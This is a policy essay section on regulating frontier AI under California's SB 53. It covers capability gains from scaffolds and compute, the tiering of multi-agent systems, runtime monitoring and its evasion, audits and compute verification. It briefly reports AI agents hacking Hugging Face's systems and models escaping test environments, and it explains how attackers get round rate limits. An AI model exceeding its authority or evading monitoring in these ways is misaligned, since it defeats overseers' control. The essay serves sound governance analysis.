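SB 27's lag restarts when a developer changes a model's weights. But people can also make a system much more capable without changing the weights. In *Position*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Google DeepMind, call such improvements non-model gains. They argue that testing models before release will protect people less as these gains grow, because a developer can't test everything that others will later build on its model.

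### Computation, tools and data

*Inference gain* comes from using more computation when a model runs. A user can let the model reason for longer, or have it make many attempts and keep the best one. Goemans and colleagues give the example of Qwen3-4B, an open-weight model with only four billion parameters. It performed about as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini when it used a technique of writing several answers and repeatedly merging groups of them into better ones. Anyone could already download Qwen3-4B, so publishing the technique made every existing copy potentially more capable.

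*Systems gain* comes from what people build around a model, such as tools, detailed instructions or a *scaffold*, a program that organises the model's work. Google's Big Sleep connected a language model to a code browser and a debugger so the model could follow code through a program and test its guesses. In 2024, Big Sleep became the first language-model agent to find a previously unknown security flaw. Most products built on models add nothing comparable. But a scaffold costs far less than a training run, and once someone publishes its design, anyone can copy it.

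*Asset gain* comes from combining a model with something its developer did not have during testing. One example in *Position* is a government giving a model its classified protocols for making weapons. The gain could be large, since earlier research found that specialised data can improve performance as much as a 1,000-fold increase in training compute would. With such data, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would perform like one trained with 10^27 on that subject. Few organisations hold such assets, which limits the danger, but those that do are unlikely to lend them to a developer for testing.

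These gains can also combine. A cyberattack agent can use its tools to recognise flaws and extra computation to search thousands of programs for them. Goemans and colleagues expect further gains from putting models into robots and from continual learning, in which a model's parameters keep changing as people use it. Continual learning would be especially hard for a tiered regime to handle, because the model in use would soon differ from the one evaluators tested.

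### Fifty attempts at a 5% chance

If a model succeeds with probability *p* on each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, as in the earlier example of an evaluator who tries only once, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. If each attempt costs $20, someone with $20 has a 5% chance of succeeding, someone with $100 has a 23% chance, and someone with $1,000 has a 92% chance. If the price of computation halved, $500 would buy the same 92% chance with the same model.

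A test result therefore means little unless the evaluators say how much they spent. Goemans and colleagues suggest asking what a person with given resources could get a model to do in a given time, instead of looking for the model's absolute limit. A regulator would have to choose the budget and update it as prices fell.

The 92% figure also holds only if the attacker can recognise a success. This is easy for someone attacking a copy of a program on their own computer, but much harder for someone with 50 recipes for a virus, who would have to try each one in a laboratory. Suppose 5% of answers are correct, and an automatic checker accepts all of those but also 10% of the wrong ones. Only about 34% of the answers it accepts will be correct (0.05 / (0.05 + 0.095)), and generating more answers doesn't improve that share.

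Repeated attempts may also keep failing on the same tasks. An average success rate of 5% could mean that the model succeeds half the time on one task in ten and never on the others, in which case fifty attempts per task would solve only about 10% of the tasks. Failed attempts can also prevent later ones. If each attack on a live network has a 5% chance of success, and each failure has a 20% chance of alerting a defender who locks the attacker out, the attacker gets in first only 21% of the time, however many attempts he makes. Repeated attempts will therefore probably help most with work that people can check easily and in private, which includes writing cyberattacks.

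### Systems made of several systems

Models can also gain capability from each other. In one common arrangement, a strong model directs weaker ones, dividing up the task and checking their work. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared 260 combinations of model, team structure and task, using models up to the generation of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On a test of web research, the workers' ability mattered more than the director's. With models from all three companies tested, strong workers under a weak director did better than weak workers under a strong one. With Anthropic's models, a weak director and strong workers scored 42%, while an all-strong team scored 32%. This was a single benchmark, so the exact margin may not mean much, but a regulator who looked only at the directing model could badly misjudge what the whole system can do.

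A weak model can also do most of the work and ask a strong one for help. In Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026), Sonnet or Haiku carries out the task and the more capable Opus advises. The company says this brings agents close to Opus's intelligence while keeping costs near Sonnet's. That is a sales claim, but *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), from ETH Zurich, supports the general idea. Language models are poor at noticing where their own reasoning fails, so the researchers trained a separate controller to decide when the weaker model should ask for help. This closed 44% to 81% of the gap in success rate between the two models, at less than half the cost of the stronger one. If the weaker model solved 50% of tasks alone and the stronger one 70%, the pair would solve between 59% and 66%.

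In a team of equals, each agent may contribute a skill that the others lack. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes a team that writes a financial report. One agent finds company filings, another extracts the figures, a third runs the calculations and a fourth combines the results. None of them could write the report alone. The researchers think artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, might first appear in a network like this. There might be no clear moment when it arrives, so they suggest watching for groups that regularly solve problems no member can solve alone.

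Teams are not always better, though. Kim and colleagues found that a centrally directed team did 81% better than a single agent at financial analysis, where the agents could work on separate parts. In a planning game where each step depended on the last, a team of agents working independently did 70% worse than a single agent. Across all the tests, the average effect of using a team was close to zero. The researchers gave teams and single agents the same total computation, which is the right way to compare designs, but their results don't show what an attacker could achieve by paying for a much larger team.

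A team can also be more capable but less reliable, because small failure rates add up across its members as they do over the steps of a long task. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) considers a job split among *n* agents, where every part must be right and nobody checks the parts. It proves that the job can be up to *n* times as likely to fail as a single part. A director who catches errors reduces this risk. Kim and colleagues estimate from logs that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times and centrally directed ones 4.4 times. Those figures measure how mistakes spread through the agents' work. The overall failure rate rose much less, from 53% for single agents to 63% for independent teams.

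### Which tier a team belongs in

The simplest rule gives a team the tier of its strongest member. It handles the adviser arrangement well, because a cheap model that consults Opus gets Opus's tier. But it doesn't account for what members can do only in combination. Suppose a company has one agent that can read payroll records but can't send anything outside, and another that can email anyone but can't see the records. Together they can leak the payroll, though neither could alone.

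Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves that this problem is general. The proof represents a team as a list of abilities, with rules such as "reading records and sending email together allow a leak". The check starts with the members' abilities, adds whatever those unlock, and repeats until nothing new appears. If a forbidden ability is on the final list, the team is unsafe, even if every member passed the same check alone. Spera also examined 900 records of AI systems using several tools and found that 42.6% included a step that needed two or more abilities at once. This suggests that the conditions for the problem are common, though it doesn't mean those systems are dangerous.

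The check is quick if someone has written down all the rules, but nobody has a complete list of what real models can do together. Evaluators could instead test the whole team, and if they tried to make the payroll agents leak, they would probably succeed. But 20 agents can form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and a team can change the day after its test. Anthropic's *Advisor tool* documentation shows that developers choose the adviser by naming a model in the request. A firm could pass its test with Opus as the adviser and then switch to the stronger Claude Fable 5.2 by editing one line.

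A third rule limits the authority that people and agents pass on at each step. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) defines delegation as handing over authority together with responsibility, accountability and clear boundaries. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) describes a system in which an agent that gives part of its job to another may pass on only some of its own permissions, and may attach conditions, such as allowing access only to data from the EU. Software then checks the whole chain of delegation each time an agent tries to act. Resources are easier to limit than actions, because a company can list the files an agent may open but not everything the agent might do with them.

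*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) gives the example of Alice, who allows her agent to trade up to $50,000 during a set period. The agent carries a digitally signed credential that names Alice as its owner and expires when the period ends. The $50,000 limit stays the same even if somebody replaces the agent's model with a stronger one.

However, smaller permissions at each step don't guarantee a small total. If Alice's agent gave ten helpers permission to trade $50,000 each, the group could trade $500,000 while every helper stayed within its limit. To prevent this, the helpers have to draw on one shared budget. The rule also does nothing to stop a team that needs no special authority, such as agents that read public papers and write instructions for making a dangerous virus.

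These rules fail in different cases, so it makes sense to use all three. The strongest member's tier is a reasonable minimum for any team that can use that member's abilities freely. Results from testing the whole team can then raise the tier, and limits on authority reduce the damage when the team changes between tests. The minimum needs an exception for trivial uses. Otherwise, the cassava app would be placed in the top tier just because it uses a frontier model to translate its menu.

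### Governing systems, companies and agents

Under *system governance*, duties fall on whoever turns a model into something much more capable. Goemans and colleagues suggest that if a coding assistant far outperforms its base model, its maker could test it for dangerous abilities and add safeguards, much as model developers do. The maker knows the scaffold best, and the model's developer can help by publishing what its own tests covered. Finding the few systems that matter among many thousands is hard. One workable trigger would be the size of the capability gain. For example, if a model with standard tools completed 20% of a set of dangerous tasks and a product built on it completed 60%, the product would need its own classification.

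Watson, in *Beyond Compute*, would instead count these gains in a single capability score. The score has 13 factors, each marked on a scale such as 0 to 10 and weighted. Running computation has a weight of 9%, scaffolding and tools 4%, and autonomy 11%. The score covers more than training compute does, but the weights make it a poor trigger. Raising a system's scaffolding mark from 0 to 10 adds only 0.4 points to a total out of 10, so a tool like Big Sleep's debugger could make a harmless model dangerous while barely changing its score.

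*Entity governance*, the company-based approach that Ball and Ramakrishnan favour, can cover these gains too. A developer might have to review a model again before letting it reason for much longer, or evaluate a new scaffold for misuse before releasing it. The approach is weak against open-weight models, and Goemans and colleagues warn that it can also turn into box-ticking or favour established companies that can afford the paperwork.

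*Agent governance* covers what agents may do and how they deal with each other. Tomašev and colleagues propose markets in which each agent has an unforgeable digital identity tied to a legal owner, and a registered role that determines which tools and data it can use. Barriers would separate groups of agents, so an agent that runs code could not directly call one with access to data. Its request would have to pass through a monitored gateway. A similar gateway between the two payroll agents could stop the leak. Automatic circuit breakers would slow or halt activity if, for example, transactions between agents suddenly surged.

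These controls require somebody to operate the market and keep agents inside it. The researchers want it separated from the open internet and the real financial system, with people checking consequential outputs. They acknowledge that each outside connection makes the market both more useful and more dangerous, and that a highly capable system might produce more output than the human checkers can review.

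### Governing computation as it runs

Inference gain requires computation, much of which happens in data centres owned by cloud companies. Under *cloud governance*, these companies could verify who their customers are, scan for signs of misuse, or look for unusual patterns of computation. Goemans and colleagues think these methods look most promising in combination.

Suppose a cloud company has a million customers, ten of whom are planning attacks. Its content scanner flags nine of the attackers (90%) and about 10,000 innocent customers (1%). Now suppose the company investigates only flagged customers whose computing use has also jumped, which is true of 80% of the flagged attackers and 1% of the other flagged customers. About seven attackers and 100 innocent customers remain, few enough for staff to compare each customer's activity with what they know about its business.

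Real signals would overlap more than this, since a security firm might trigger both. An attacker's use of computation also might not stand out at all, and 50 attempts at $20 each certainly wouldn't. Scanning raises privacy problems too, particularly for customers who rent hardware for confidential work. Goemans and colleagues say nobody has yet investigated in depth whether cloud governance is feasible.

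*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives a more detailed list of 20 mechanisms that regulators could use while models run. Six monitor what a system does, seven verify that the monitoring is accurate and seven restrict the system. Fifteen already have a commercial basis at one or more of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon. These include counting the tokens in each request, tracing requests to an account, filtering outputs, limiting the rate of requests and cutting off a customer.

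A rate limit that allowed the attacker only five attempts instead of 50 would cut his chance of success from 92% to 23%. He could get back to 92% by using ten accounts, so the limit works only if the provider can tell that the accounts belong to one person.

The verification mechanisms are less advanced. Secure hardware can already attest which program it is running, but the large providers don't yet offer this to customers who call their models. Ansari expects the rollout to take two or three years. Mathematical proofs can show that a particular small model produced a particular answer, but they are still far too slow for frontier models.

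A mechanism that exists may still not stop a determined opponent. Ansari rates each one against opponents with different skills and roles:

| Opponent | Mechanisms rated adequate, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| User with few resources | 13 |
| User with moderate resources | 6 |
| User with a state's resources | 3 |
| State that runs the model on its own infrastructure | 0 |

Against the last opponent, 17 mechanisms fail and 3 help partially: secure hardware, cryptographic signatures on an agent's use of tools, and rate limits. Nearly all the others depend on the cooperation of whoever runs the model. This includes a person running an open-weight model at home, where no provider can count tokens or close the account. The ratings are largely one researcher's judgement. A second rater checked how ready seven of the mechanisms were and agreed exactly on five, but did not check the ratings of how well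 the mechanisms work against each opponent.

The useful mechanisms also depend on who is regulating. A national government can order providers to identify customers, filter outputs or cut off access. Countries that sign a treaty gain more from verification, because they can set up a shared authority whose checks they all accept. Industry self-regulation comes out weakest, and making models' written reasoning visible is the only mechanism rated as a main tool for it. For all of these regulators, monitoring individual requests can amount to reading people's private messages, a problem that rules on training mostly avoid.

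### How much the base model still decides

One objection is that the base model still largely determines how capable an agent can be. Goemans and colleagues accept that Big Sleep and many other well-known agents used models at or near the frontier, which would make the model the best place to intervene. Repeated attempts also add little when the model rarely succeeds. If it succeeds only once in 10,000 attempts, 50 attempts give it a 0.5% chance of at least one success, and it would need about 25,600 to reach 92%. If it can't do the task at all, no number of attempts will help. Kim and colleagues also found that more capable models tended to do better in every team structure they tested.

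Goemans and colleagues reply that the capability of weaker systems matters too. Even if the best systems always use the best models, non-model gains increase what people can do with cheap and freely available ones, so more people can reach a dangerous level. Goemans and colleagues want the other kinds of governance to supplement rules on models, not replace them. They tell critics who consider these alternatives premature that waiting until model-level rules have clearly failed would leave nothing ready to take over.

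As in the dispute over thresholds, the answer depends on the danger. The reply is stronger for help with making a virus than for cyberattacks, where defenders can add the same tools and computation to better models. The size of the gain matters for both, and Goemans and colleagues call for much better measurements of it. Regulators could use those measurements to set safety margins. If tools and extra computation typically raised a model's success rate on a dangerous task from 5% to 30% within a year of its release, regulators should choose the model's tier as if it already succeeded 30% of the time.

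## Checking that systems are in the right tier

A regulator needs an honest test result before it can add a safety margin to it. But the regulator mostly relies on reports, while the developer knows how much compute it used, which tests it ran, how hard it tried on them, and what its staff do with models that nobody outside has seen.

Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 had a public and a private version. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the public version said that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and said that this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. A doubling is one of the thresholds in Anthropic's own policy, so someone who read only the public version would have thought the company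 was below that threshold, while the private version left open the possibility that it was not. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), based on the private version and other internal data, agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed its early warning threshold.

*The California Report* proposed a "trust but verify" approach to this problem, and SB 53 follows it. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) explain the approach in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment guide to putting such laws into practice. The state trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while government bodies get the power to check. Singer and colleagues think California's early choices, such as which companies to cover, how detailed safety frameworks must be and how to triage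 incident reports, will shape its handling of AI risks for years.

### Declarations and published frameworks

The weakest check is to ask developers to declare how much compute they used to train a model. This takes a developer a few hours and puts honest companies' models in the right tier. But Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the rules he examined in the EU, the United States and Britain all rely on self-reported figures. None of the three has an independent technical way to verify that a figure is accurate or that a developer has disclosed every relevant training run.

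This makes it harder for California to decide which companies its law covers. Officials can check revenue against audited accounts, but a company that reports a largest training run of 9 × 10^25 operations falls outside the law based on a figure that only the company has. Officials could at least ask for the number of parameters, tokens and chips, and the length of the run. The compute calculated from parameters and tokens should roughly match the compute calculated from chips and time, so a dishonest company would have to falsify several records consistently.

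Published frameworks let anyone compare what a company promised with what it did. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, but had not done so for its latest models (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). The group needed no special access to notice that a document was missing, but it would have had much more trouble noticing errors in a published one.

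How well this works depends on how detailed the framework is. A promise to run a named test every three months is much easier to break than a promise to test "appropriately", so a law that punishes broken promises gives companies a reason to make vague ones. But *From Principles to Rules*, a paper on frontier AI regulation, warns that specific rules go out of date and encourage box-ticking. It recommends starting with broad principles, closely supervising how developers apply them, urgently building up regulators' expertise, and adding more specific rules over time.

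That plan depends on close supervision, because unsupervised principles are little more than self-regulation. Until California has the staff for it, the state could require companies to state in every framework their thresholds, the test for each one, the effort put into testing and the date of the next review, but let them choose the content. An official can check that those items are there, and later that the company did what it wrote, without knowing the best way to test a model for biology skills.

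### Incident reports

Incident reports can reveal failures that every test missed, and they require almost no work until something goes wrong. They work only if the law's definition of an incident covers what happened. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, California said the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 after vetoing a broader bill, SB 1047. Scott Wiener, the legislator behind both bills, says the veto was a mistake.

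A broader definition would bring in more reports, most of them unimportant. Suppose California received 2,000 a year, ten of which revealed a danger to other companies. At two hours each, a first reading would take 4,000 hours, or the time of two or three officials. If those officials cost the state $500,000 a year, each important report would cost $50,000 to find, which is very cheap if it prevents a serious attack. The ten would be hard to recognise. Damage so far is a poor guide, since a model that escapes its test environment and does no harm may have the same fault as one that later does a lot of harm. Officials would do better to ask whether the system exceeded its authority and whether other developers' systems could fail in the same way.

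Officials also shouldn't assume that a lack of reports means a lack of incidents. A developer that monitors its agents closely will find more incidents than one that doesn't, so a regulator that punished companies for how many they reported would discourage monitoring. Employees are another source of information. SB 53 forbids retaliation against staff who report catastrophic risks and requires anonymous reporting channels, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains. An engineer may know about a training run that the company never declared, though the state can't count on anyone coming forward.

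### Outside audits

An auditor can check whether a company's evidence supports its conclusions. METR (2026) did this for part of Anthropic's February risk report, in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the report's argument for it inadequate, and relied instead on other evidence, including its own tests. A staff survey cited in the report was small and offered only coarse answers. In its published summary, Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no", which an official who read only that summary would probably not have caught.

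Voluntary audits depend on the company's goodwill. In early 2026, METR assessed the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. None of the four could veto the public report, which was an improvement on earlier arrangements. But METR made concessions, which it discloses in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Any company could drop out without the public knowing if it did so before approving the use of its information. All of them could redact what they had shared. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, partly because its work depends on good relations with the companies. An auditor with a legal right to see documents would have less need for such concessions.

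Money can compromise an audit too. METR takes donations, and companies give it access and free use of their models. Anthropic will instead pay the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Anthropic itself says pooled or government funding would be better. If developers paid into a common fund and the regulator chose the auditors, an auditor could report bad results without losing the client.

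### Evaluators inside the companies

Most outside tests have examined a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. These tests also reveal little about a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every internal use. Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside the company, ideally with an employee's access.

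Anthropic gave METR access of this kind. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks there, held about 15 interviews and took no payment. That is only about half a year of one person's work. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the figure were near 1.3 times or 3 times. So even an evaluator with very good access may not be able to tell which side of a threshold a company is on.

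The public also has to take much of the conclusion on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. That is a fair reason not to publish the evidence, but it doesn't justify withholding it from a regulator bound to secrecy.

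OpenAI's evaluators have less freedom. In September 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outsiders "employee-like access", and in November the company announced pilots with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes a safety researcher, Sydney Von Arx, as saying that none of the four groups can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an OpenAI employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must tell the company before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that there are no standards for such work yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

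Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out further conditions. OpenAI approves the evaluators and decides whether to grant any additional access they request. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which outsiders know least about, although a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will see the full findings. Apollo's six-person team, which will stay for four months, can't publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the team establishes it independently. But the team can tell the public when OpenAI refuses to confirm something. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the programme and thinks the partners are credible, but says it doesn't meet Altman's commitment.

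A right to disclose refusals is valuable because it exposes secrecy, but it doesn't give evaluators any influence. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if the findings carry little weight in a company's decisions. A law could give the findings more weight by requiring a developer to answer a serious one in writing before it continues.

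### Checking the compute itself

All these checks depend on records that the developer controls. Ansari examines 20 ways to use hardware and data centres to govern computing, many of which would produce evidence harder to fake.

Cloud companies already record how many chip-hours each customer uses, because they charge for them. These records don't cover chips that a developer owns, and no single company's records show the total for a run split among several clouds. With the chips from the earlier examples, 10^26 operations take about 69 million chip-hours. A developer that split the run evenly among four clouds would use about 17 million on each, so each company would see only a quarter of the run unless they pooled their figures.

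Electricity meters provide a rough upper limit on how much computing a data centre could have done. If each of those chips draws one kilowatt, including its cooling, the run takes 69 million kilowatt-hours. A data centre that used only 7 million could have done at most about a tenth of it. But using 69 million doesn't prove that a site trained a model, because it might have been simulating the climate. Software can help distinguish AI training from other computing. In one set of experiments, it identified training with 95% accuracy from signals such as power and network traffic, but nobody has systematically tested it against a developer that disguises its work.

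A counter built into each chip would be better evidence. Nvidia's H100 chips already count their operations for debugging, but the chips' owners can access the counters through the firmware. Ansari cites an estimate that secure versions would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. If work began in January 2027, regulators could start relying on them between mid-2032 and 2035.

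Inspectors can already visit data centres, but visits take a lot of labour. According to Ansari, the highest of the four assurance levels in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) would combine short-notice visits, destructive tests of sample chips and continuous monitoring designed to detect deception. *Frontier AI Auditing* says its highest levels are not yet feasible. Ansari thinks governments should settle for hardware that reveals tampering, much as nuclear inspectors do, instead of hardware that nobody can tamper with. This seems sensible for domestic rules, since a regulator can demand an explanation for a broken seal.

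Even perfect meters would confirm only the amount of compute, not what the model can do.

### The price of not looking

If a test that reveals dangerous abilities brings stricter duties, a developer saves money by testing weakly. A large enough fine for dangerous abilities found later can remove that incentive.

Suppose thorough testing costs *c*, the model has the dangerous ability with probability *p*, and the strict tier's duties cost *D*. A developer that tests properly expects to pay *c* + *pD*. One that doesn't test pays nothing at first, but if the model has the ability, there is a chance *q* that somebody later proves it and the developer pays a fine *F*. Its expected fine is *pqF*, so testing is cheaper only if

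*F* > (*D* + *c*/*p*) / *q*

With testing at $1 million, duties at $20 million and a 20% chance that the model has the ability, the developer saves an expected $5 million by not looking. The fine that outweighs this depends on the chance of discovery:

| Chance that someone later proves the ability | Fine needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | $50 million |
| 25% | $100 million |
| 10% | $250 million |
| 2% | $1.25 billion |

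SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation. With a 25% chance of discovery, a single such fine costs the developer $50,000 on average, a hundredth of what it saved.

Thousands of researchers and criminals probe a released model, so the chance that someone discovers it is in the wrong tier may be fairly high. Hardly anyone outside the company can probe a model that only its staff use, and a court is unlikely to make up for this by imposing a $1.25 billion fine for skipping a $1 million test. Internal models therefore need inspection more than released ones do. A $100 million fine would also do little to deter a start-up with $10 million, which would go bankrupt. For small companies with dangerous models, checks before release make more sense than penalties afterwards.

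Large fines could also punish developers for honest mistakes. A developer may test well and still miss an ability that appears only when somebody builds a better scaffold a year later. The fine should depend on whether a competent evaluator could have found the ability at the time of release, and developers should keep records of their testing so that a court can decide this.

Money isn't the only incentive, and some developers do test their systems carefully. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra thoroughly enough to conclude that it had reached the Critical level, which brought the company extra duties. Amodei argues that job candidates reward companies for responsible practices, and that competitors then copy those practices. Both examples involve famous companies with a reputation to protect, so penalties are needed most for little-known developers.

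### Checking thousands of small systems

Nobody could afford to audit every small system. At $200,000 each, audits of 100,000 systems would cost $20 billion. Some of the work can be done once for many systems. For example, the developer of a general-purpose model can test it for dangerous abilities on behalf of thousands of products that use it, but a hospital is better placed to check how a classifier performs on its own patients.

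The regulator can sample the rest. Suppose it checks 400 systems at random for $5,000 each and finds eight in the wrong tier. For $2 million, it can estimate that about 2% of all the systems are misplaced, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.9% to 3.9%. The 400 checks would give nearly the same precision for a million systems.

Random samples are bad at finding rare dangers. If ten of the 100,000 systems are dangerous, a sample of 400 has only about a 4% chance of including any of them. Random checks also don't deter much, because each maker has a 0.4% chance of an inspection. Only a fine above $2.5 million would deter a company that saves $10,000 by declaring the wrong tier. Regulators should therefore keep some checks random, to learn how often systems are in the wrong tier, and aim the others at systems with complaints, incidents or unusual permissions.

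All of this takes skilled people, who are scarce. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer and colleagues say California will need to strengthen its capacity to evaluate AI. The later moves of the paper's contributors show how small the field is. One writer has since joined Anthropic, another has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. Such moves spread knowledge, but they also mean that regulators will often check the work of former colleagues or future employers.

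### When jurisdictions draw different lines

A developer that dislikes one jurisdiction's rules can move to another. United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* compares this to merchants who docked a few miles along the coast to avoid a king's tax. Moving helps less when the law applies to everyone who sells in a market. If European customers bring in $400 million a year in profit and the EU's duties cost $50 million, the developer will comply wherever its offices are. A company that publishes its weights for free or uses its best models only internally can threaten to leave more credibly, because it has fewer local customers to lose.

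Companies that stay may have to do the same work several times. If five jurisdictions each required their own annual audit at $200,000, the total cost of $1 million would be trivial for a company with $5 billion in revenue but a tenth of revenue for a company with $10 million. Different rules can therefore protect the largest companies from competition.

Companies subject to several governments' rules may follow the strictest rule everywhere. This is easy when one duty includes another, since a report filed within 72 hours also meets a 15-day deadline. It doesn't work if one government requires a company to publish something that another wants kept secret. Different thresholds also leave regulators with different information. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations is presumed to pose systemic risk in the EU but isn't a frontier model in California, so EU regulators might know about a fault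 that California regulators don't.

Rules seem to be converging even without a treaty. CSIS sees an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks, with bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as well as the three state laws. *The AI Governance Arbitrage* goes further, proposing that governments recognise each other's safety certificates, based on shared technical standards. Countries that can't afford a large regulator would benefit most. But a shared certificate is only as reliable as the weakest body that can issue it, and if a common definition is wrong, every country makes the same mistake.

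The Council on Foreign Relations' *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal. Time to Embrace It* predicts that AI governance will increasingly emerge where organisations use the technology, such as in credit departments, drug laboratories and city governments. That is a good argument for varied rules about use, because hospitals and banks differ between countries, but a weaker one for varied rules about frontier models, whose weights are the same everywhere. Variety also lets governments compare rules and adopt the better ones. For example, if New York's 72-hour deadline produces better warnings than California's 15 days, California can copy it.

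Governments could get much of the benefit of common definitions by measuring things in the same way, even if they disagree on how much risk to accept. They could adopt one method for counting training compute, one form for incident reports and one way of reporting the effort put into a test. The EU and California could then use the same audited compute figure, even if the EU compared it with a threshold of 10^25 operations and California with one of 10^26.
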